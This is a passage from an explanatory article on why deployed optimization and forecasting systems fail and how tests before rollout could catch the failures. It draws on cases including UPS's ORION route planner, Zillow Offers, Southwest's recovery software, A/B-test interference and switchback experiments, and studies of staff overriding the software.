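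A model can also worsen results by slowing down the site. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site by about 30%, the share of visitors who booked fell by about 0.5%. A model that raised bookings by 0.3% but caused the same delay would therefore reduce bookings overall.

Other companies have had similar problems. Indeed's *Normalized Entropy or Apply Rate?* describes software on the job site that ranked matches by all positive application outcomes, although the company wanted more hires. At Pinterest, different parts of an advertising system used different versions of the numerical profiles behind its predictions, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026). This mismatch made a complex model perform noticeably worse in live use than in offline tests.

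Machine-learning projects at Booking.com still tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects. But the review covers models that had already succeeded, so it can't show how many others failed.

### Why published failures are a biased sample

Suppose companies use 1,000 optimizers and 100 of them worsen the results they were meant to improve, 10 severely and 90 slightly. If the public learns of eight severe failures and two slight ones, 80% of the known failures are severe, compared with 10% of all failures. Severe failures occur in 1% of all the optimizers.

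Southwest's collapse led to a Senate hearing, and Louisville's late buses led to an audit. A shop whose ordering software loses 1% of sales leads to neither. Its managers may not know about the loss, and if they do, they have little reason to publish it. Even companies that publish research, such as TikTok and Pandora, hold back some figures.

The bias probably also affects how common each cause appears. Online advertising is overrepresented because companies can run experiments on it cheaply, and those experiments are good at revealing a wrong objective. Feedback loops may be underrepresented because, for example, an airline whose forecasts become more accurate as its revenue falls has no obvious reason to investigate them.

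Unsuccessful projects that never reach customers are also easy to miss. In *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search*, Haldar and colleagues (2019) are unusually open about theirs, reporting that their unsuccessful attempts outnumbered the successful ones and that their first neural network left bookings unchanged.

Companies also have reasons to publicize success, so comparing published failures with published successes would not give a failure rate. Jannach and Jugovac (2019) found in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* that researchers had still not settled on a realistic way to measure the business effects of recommendation software.

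### UPS's route planner

Some optimizers have brought large gains, as seat control did at American Airlines. Another well-documented success is ORION, the route planner of the delivery company UPS. It gives each of about 55,000 American drivers an order for visiting roughly 140 to 160 stops a day.

*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the first version of UPS's routing system failed in field tests. The system looked for the cheapest route that met the delivery times. The order of stops changed from day to day and did not match the way workers had loaded the van, so drivers would have lost time looking for packages. The system also scheduled deliveries to businesses late in the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting packages from them, and its maps put some customers in the wrong place. It had both objective misspecification and an input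 fault, but UPS found them before drivers had to use the routes. UPS stopped testing and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or end the project.

The team spent months working out routes by hand to learn what made a good one. They then changed the objective to minimize, in simplified form,

$\text{travel} + \text{waiting} + \text{lateness} + \sum_i \left(a_i E_i + b_i L_i\right)$

The first three terms are costs. $E_i$ and $L_i$ are how many places too early or too late customer $i$ comes in the order of stops, compared with a range based on past deliveries. The weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ set the penalty for these deviations. The software could still change a familiar route, but only if the saving outweighed the penalty. The team also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets.

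In 2008, UPS tried the new version on every route at a centre with about 20 drivers in York, Pennsylvania. Testing all the routes together prevented one route from looking better at another's expense. Results improved only after the team corrected the data and trained the staff. UPS tested it at two more centres the next year, then at eight others. During the national rollout, each centre had to show a set improvement for at least two weeks before the team moved on.

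By December 2015, ORION had saved $320 million in total, compared with an estimated cost of $295 million to build it and install it everywhere. Once all drivers were using it, UPS expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year and cut driving by 100 million miles a year, or about seven miles per driver per working day.

The evidence is good, though weaker than a randomized experiment would provide. Holland and his co-authors worked for UPS and wrote the article for a prize competition, but a finance group outside the project checked the savings. The team tracked each centre's performance before, during and after the change. Centres had to update their work measurements and check their existing routes before starting, so some of the gain may have come from better planning data. Some drivers could still plan better routes than ORION.

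## Which tests before full rollout would have caught these failures?

UPS found the flaws in its first route planner during field tests, before drivers had to depend on it. In most of the other cases, the owners could have had a similar warning, often for far less money. The table gives one suitable test for each of nine cases, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. All its verdicts were made in hindsight, when it is easy to know what to test.

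| Test | Case | Would it have caught the failure? (judged after the event) |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what a round trip pays | Citi Bike's rewards | Almost certainly |
| Time about 100 bus stops, then drive trial runs | Louisville's school buses | Very likely, if the routes used the shorter times |
| Compare factory orders with shops' orders, shoe by shoe | Nike's shoe planning | Very likely |
| Compare accepted with rejected offers | Zillow Offers | Probably for adverse selection, but not for the slowdown in prices |
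| Replay a past storm with far more late cancellations | Southwest's recovery software | Probably |
| Simulate passengers who take the cheapest open fare | Airline seat control | Probably |
| Call a few thousand customers and leave a random group alone | Phone company's plan recommendations | Almost certainly |
| Switch advertisements off in some regions | eBay's search advertisements | Yes, as eBay's own experiment showed |
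| Divide advertisers' budgets as well as users | Snap's advertising auction | Uncertain, because Snap has not explained the cause |

### Measuring the assumptions

Some tests need only a stopwatch or a calculator. Louisville's plan averaged about 11 stops per morning run, so timing three buses on three runs each would have supplied about 100 stop times in one morning. If those times have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, their average is accurate to within about 6 seconds, which is easily enough to distinguish AlphaRoute's figure of 30 seconds per stop from the district's figure of 60. The district could have run this test in any school term after it signed its first contract in June 2021.

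Trial runs on the finished routes would have tested more, including whether a bus could reach its third school on time. But the final routes arrived in mid-July, when the buses had no pupils and the roads had no school traffic. The district would have needed the routes by spring to test them under normal school conditions.

Lyft could have tested its bicycle rewards on paper, by working out what riders earn if they empty a station and then refill it.

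Such checks work only for assumptions that somebody has written down. The phone company's campaign relied on the assumption that a call would not prompt anyone to leave, which is easy to overlook because it seems harmless.

### Why a backtest can pass a failing system

A backtest runs the system on past data and compares its output with what happened. It suits forecasts of things the owner cannot influence, such as the weather, but its results can be badly wrong when customers respond to the system's decisions.

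On the earlier flight, with 100 seats and fares of $200 and $400, 60 of the 100 travellers would pay the high fare if they had to. The airline has been protecting 60 seats. Its records show 40 low-fare sales, 36 high-fare sales and 24 people who asked for a low fare and left without buying. The new system forecasts 36 high-fare sales, the same number as in the records, so it protects 36 seats.

| | Low-fare sales | High-fare sales | Revenue |
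|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flight, 60 seats protected | 40 | 36 | $22,400 |
| Backtest, 36 seats protected | 64 | 36 | $27,200 |
| Real flight, 36 seats protected | 64 | 21.6 | $21,440 |

The backtest predicts 21% more revenue, but the airline gets 4% less. In the backtest, the 24 extra cheap seats go to the 24 people who had left. On a real flight, they go to whoever books next, and 60% of those people would have paid $400.

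A backtest can also miss adverse selection. In the earlier example of $300,000 homes, the company overpays by an average of $12,000 for the homes it buys, even though its average error across all homes is zero. Zillow had been buying homes since 2018, so it could have compared its errors on the homes it bought with its errors on homes whose owners refused its offers and later sold to someone else, at least where sale prices are public.

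*Testing the Validity of a Demand Model* proposes judging a model by the results of its decisions rather than by its fit to the data. The paper applies this test to consumer loans and finds that simple models can fail the usual tests of fit and still lead to prices that do about as well as prices set with perfect knowledge of demand. The airline's model, by contrast, fits the records perfectly but leads to bad decisions.

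### Stress tests and simulated customers

A sensitivity test changes one assumption at a time, such as how long a bus waits at each stop, and checks how much the plan's results change. A stress test runs the system under conditions worse than any it has operated in.

Southwest could have based a test on its smaller collapse of October 2021, adding cancellations step by step and cutting the notice from a day to two hours. This would have revealed the point at which the backlog of broken crew schedules stopped clearing. In the earlier example, that point comes at 80 disrupted assignments an hour. An airline that knows its limit can cut its timetable as a storm approaches, but Southwest didn't do so until 26 December. The test would have needed to include both programs and the human schedulers, because the trouble arose from how they worked together.

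Zillow could have done a rough stress test by hand. The 9,680 homes it bought in the third quarter of 2021, at about $400,000 each, were worth roughly $3.9 billion. If they resold for 5% less than forecast, Zillow would lose about $190 million. Choosing a bad enough scenario is harder, and Zillow's own simulations did not include one.

In a closed-loop simulation, the system's decisions affect simulated customers, whose purchases become the data for its next decision. Kleywegt and colleagues' simulation produced the spiral only because some of its passengers would take either fare. An airline that believes each passenger wants just one fare would probably simulate passengers that way, and its system would pass the test. Testers therefore need to include customers who behave in ways the system does not allow for.

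Simulated shops for AI agents may have a similar weakness, since AI models have made a profit in Andon Labs' simulated business but lost money in its latest real trial. A fair check would be to run the same shop in simulation and in real life, and see whether changes that raise simulated profit also raise real profit.

Adversarial testing means asking people to exploit the system before the public can. The choice of testers matters. Anthropic's AI-run shop, for example, held up far better against office staff who had tired of pressing it for discounts than against journalists. Paying testers a share of what they extract would give them a reason to keep trying. Even then, passing the test shows only that the system resisted those testers for as long as they tried.

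### Shadow mode and pilots

In shadow mode, the system runs on live data and records its decisions, but nobody carries them out. This is good for finding faulty inputs and impossible plans. Southwest could have counted how often Baker, its aircraft program, kept a flight on the schedule when it had no crew. Instacart might have noticed that reports from stores were hours old.

When two systems run side by side, staff may enter the same orders in both, as happened at Nike. Shadow mode also cannot test how customers react to the new system's decisions, because customers never see them. A system prone to spiral-down would look stable, because it would be learning from sales made under the old system's fares.

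A pilot carries out the decisions on a small scale, so it can reveal such reactions, but it may still mislead about how staff will behave later. In 2008 the Spanish fashion chain Zara tried software that recommended prices for its clearance sales, and revenue rose by almost 6%. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that when Zara introduced the software more widely in 2010, managers too often ignored its recommendations. They still watched how fast stock sold, as they had under the old method, although their goal was revenue.

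Zara then changed the screen to show the revenue figure that the software was maximizing. This made no significant difference until the company added a reference point for comparison. After both changes, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%.

A pilot can also be too small to cause the problem. If a navigation system sends 1% of drivers down a country road, the road stays clear, so the advice appears to work.

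### How many customers does a trial need?

A randomized trial needs a holdout, a randomly chosen group kept off the system. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a common rule for the number of customers needed in each group:

$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and $\delta$ is the smallest effect the company wants to detect. With this many customers, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For a yes-or-no outcome with an average rate of $p$, $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$.

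Suppose the phone company had wanted to notice a rise in departures from 6.4% to 7.4%. The average rate is 6.9%, so each group needs

$\frac{16 \times 0.069 \times 0.931}{0.01^2} \approx 10{,}300$

customers, and the company has to wait three months to see who leaves. The calls actually raised departures by 3.6 points, and about 930 customers per group would have had an 80% chance of revealing that. Calling 930 people would have driven away about 33 of them, compared with about 1,900 in the campaign. The company could not have known in advance that the effect would be so large, but even the bigger trial would have called less than a fifth as many people.

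Sales are harder to measure than departures because a few customers spend a lot and most spend nothing. Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 advertising experiments at US retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of people. The standard deviation of sales per customer was commonly ten times the average. At that ratio, detecting a 1% change in sales takes

$16 \times \left(\frac{10}{0.01}\right)^2 = 16 \text{ million}$

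customers in each group. The typical experiment in their collection left a confidence interval more than 100 percentage points wide for the return on investment, so it often could not tell a very profitable campaign from a losing one.

A stress test suits a failure as rare as Southwest's collapse better than a randomized trial, because an airline running a trial might wait years for a single event in either group.

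### When customers compete for the same drivers

Even a very large A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions, can mislead when both groups draw on the same limited supply.

Suppose a food-delivery company has 100 drivers and receives 120 orders an hour. Its old software waits for a nearby driver, and each delivery takes an hour of a driver's time. New software reserves a driver as soon as an order arrives, however far away, so each delivery takes 72 minutes. The company tries it on a random half of its customers:

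| Who has the new software | Old-software orders delivered | New-software orders delivered | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 of 120 | – | 100 |
| Half the customers | 28 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 88 |
| Everyone | – | 83 of 120 | 83 |

In the trial, customers with the new software get first pick of the drivers and use up 72 of the 100 driver-hours, so the software appears to more than double deliveries. Adopting it for everyone, however, cuts deliveries by 17%. The trial is misleading because of interference, which means that the treatment of one customer affects the results of another. Adding customers to the trial would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

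Interference can also make a good change look bad. Suppose a holiday-rental site gets 80 bookings a night at $100. If it raised every price to $110, it would lose four bookings but increase revenue from $8,000 to $8,360. If it tested the increase on only half its homes, many guests would book the other half instead. The $110 homes might get 30 bookings, for revenue of $3,300, and the $100 homes 48, for revenue of $4,800, so the site would abandon a profitable increase. Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023), in *Price Experimentation and Interference*, show that this problem can make ordinary price tests get the direction of the effect on profit wrong. They applied their model to published estimates for Airbnb in major US cities and found that the error was possible in every market.

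In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) describe how Airbnb measured interference directly by running two test designs at once. In a quarter of the groups of similar homes, Airbnb assigned higher or lower fees home by home. In the rest, it assigned the same fee treatment to every home in a group, so guests comparing similar homes were less likely to see both fees. The researchers estimate that interference caused about a third of the loss in bookings measured in the home-by-home test. A second experiment, on price suggestions, was too small to show whether there was interference.

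Advertisers' budgets can cause the same trouble. If Snap had tried its cheaper auction on half its users, advertisers' software might have moved money to that half, making revenue there look healthy while reducing it in the other half. Dividing each advertiser's budget between the two halves beforehand would have prevented this.

**Tests by region.** The delivery company could give the new software to some cities and not others. Drivers rarely cross between cities, so the company would see the true fall of 17%. The drawback is that $n$ in the formula is now the number of cities. If results vary between cities with a standard deviation of 10%, the test needs about six cities in each group to detect a 17% fall, and 64 to detect a 5% fall.

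**Switchback tests.** A company can instead switch between the two versions over time in the same place. *Switchback Tests and Randomized Experimentation Under Network Effects at DoorDash* (Kastelman and Ramesh, 2018) describes how the delivery company randomly chose a version for each region every 30 minutes. Each half-hour in each region counts as one observation, so two weeks in one region provide 672. A slow half-hour tends to follow another slow one, so these observations are not fully independent.

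The main danger is carryover, when one version's effects last into the next period. In the delivery example, drivers sent on long trips by the new software would still be busy when the old software took over. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, note that surge pricing's effect typically takes one or two hours to fade, which is two to four of DoorDash's periods. Kastelman and Ramesh describe an algorithm that avoids long deliveries and leaves them for the other version in the next period. DoorDash checks for this by comparing the share of deliveries that each version handles, and restarts the test with longer periods or larger regions if it finds a problem.

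Longer switchback periods reduce carryover but provide fewer observations. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) uses a ride-sharing platform's past experiments to choose the balance. The best design's periods were on average about twice as long as the platform's existing ones, and it cut the mean squared error by 33% in simulations on historical data. Switchbacks still detect slow changes in habits poorly, because everyone keeps experiencing both versions. Feng and Bauman (2022), in *Balancing Network Effects, Learning Effects, and Power in Experiments*, say that no single design at DoorDash meets all these demands.

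These complicated designs are sometimes unnecessary. *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies changes that move a customer's chance of booking in the same direction however many homes or drivers are free. For such changes, an ordinary A/B test exaggerates the effect but keeps false alarms at the intended rate, and it is more likely to detect a real effect than methods that remove the bias. The ordinary test can fail badly if a change raises bookings when supply is plentiful and lowers them when it is scarce, as a new surge-pricing rule might. The result concerns bookings, not profit, so it does not justify the rental site's price test. It also does not cover the delivery example, because the new software changes how long each driver is busy.

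### Staged rollout and the decision to stop

In a staged rollout, a company extends the system to perhaps 1% of customers, then 10%, then half, and writes a rule beforehand for when to reverse it. The rule matters because people who have spent months on a project find it hard to stop. Louisville's district leaders expected late buses at more than 70 schools and went ahead. A limit agreed in spring, such as late buses at ten schools, might have led them to stop the launch, but only if the district had also kept a workable timetable to fall back on.

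Some decisions are hard to reverse. A company can restore an old price in minutes, but Zillow still had 10,000 homes to sell at the start of 2022. Zillow also couldn't check its resale forecast for a home until the home sold, so it would have had to hold its purchases steady for several months at each stage, but it wanted to catch up with competitors.

Rules for reversal also produce false alarms. If a company watches 20 unrelated measures and each has a 2.5% chance of falsely showing a significant drop, it will reverse about 40% of harmless changes. Choosing one or two main measures in advance prevents most of these false alarms. To detect harm that builds up slowly, such as people learning to ignore advertisements, the company can keep a small group of users on the old version after the rollout.

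### Should staff be able to overrule the software?

Many companies rely on their staff to catch the software's mistakes, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed, even within one industry. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% at a car parts retailer. The overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing but hurt with mature and declining ones.

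Yet profitability rose by 4.92% in the car parts experiment described in the first section (Kesavan and colleagues, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). One important difference is that these merchants changed the forecast and let the algorithm calculate the order. A merchant may know that demand for a part will rise but be poor at working out how many to order. Flicker's experiments support this explanation, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. A method that converted managers' forecasts into orders did better than either the managers' own orders or the algorithm alone. But the two car parts experiments may have differed in other ways.

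A third study of car parts suggests that staff intervene too often. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports that managers overrode the software's advice on which parts to stock in 48% of decisions. In 38% of decisions they probably should not have, so about four in five overrides were likely mistakes. Managers did better with new products and unpredictable demand, and worse under pressure from independent shop owners, who wanted to hold less stock.

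A broader study, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones, especially large ones, usually improved it. These results concern accuracy, not profit, and the airline analysts' inflated forecasts may still have raised profit.

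The fashion retailer Zalando tested whether it could block only the bad overrides that managers made to its pricing algorithm. The algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers can lower the price further, but only by applying the same discount in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments. The first covered about 33,000 products and only the half of overrides that looked worst by predicted profit margin. Blocking those overrides raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and more than tripled profit on these products.

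The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked every override in the treatment group. Blocking them all had no significant effect on overall profit, but blocking the more promising half reduced profit. If Zalando had relied on the first experiment alone, it might have banned all overrides. Both trials lasted about two weeks, so they probably missed the cost of clearing any clothes left unsold at the higher prices.

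Staff can also set limits in advance instead of judging each decision. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) gives the example of a petrol station whose manager caps the price at $5.00 because a nearby rival charges $4.80. In the paper's mathematical analysis, such limits can help if the algorithm uses the wrong model, learns from bad data or ignores competitors. The limits usually add nothing if the algorithm is already approaching the best decision as data accumulate.

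San Francisco's school district involved people even earlier. Its officials used an interactive tool to explore thousands of nearly optimal sets of school start times before choosing one, and the new schedule saves $5 million a year, according to the special issue's introduction. In Louisville, the coordinators who knew the roads did not examine the routes until a few weeks before school opened.

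### The case against more testing

Testing delays good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose every change either earns or loses $1 million a year once all customers have it, and a trial gives it to half of them for three months. In the first year, the trial reduces the gain from a good change to $875,000 and the loss from a bad one to $125,000. If the trial always gives the right answer and costs nothing to run, launching everything untested is better only when more than 87.5% of changes are good. Technology companies report far lower success rates.

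If a third of changes are good and the rest are bad, the trial in this example earns an average of about $208,000 per change in the first year. A company that spends more than that on each trial would do better over that year to leave its product alone. The usual 80% chance of detection means a company will also miss one in five useful changes of the size it planned for, and more of the smaller ones. A trial may be little better than a guess for a small shop that would need millions of customers to measure an effect.

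Delaying a rollout for more testing can also leave people with something worse than the untested system. If Instacart had started a three-month trial of its shorter data window in March 2020, the worst of the stockpiling would have passed before the trial ended. Louisville could have tested its new routes for another year, but it had too few drivers to keep running the old ones on time.
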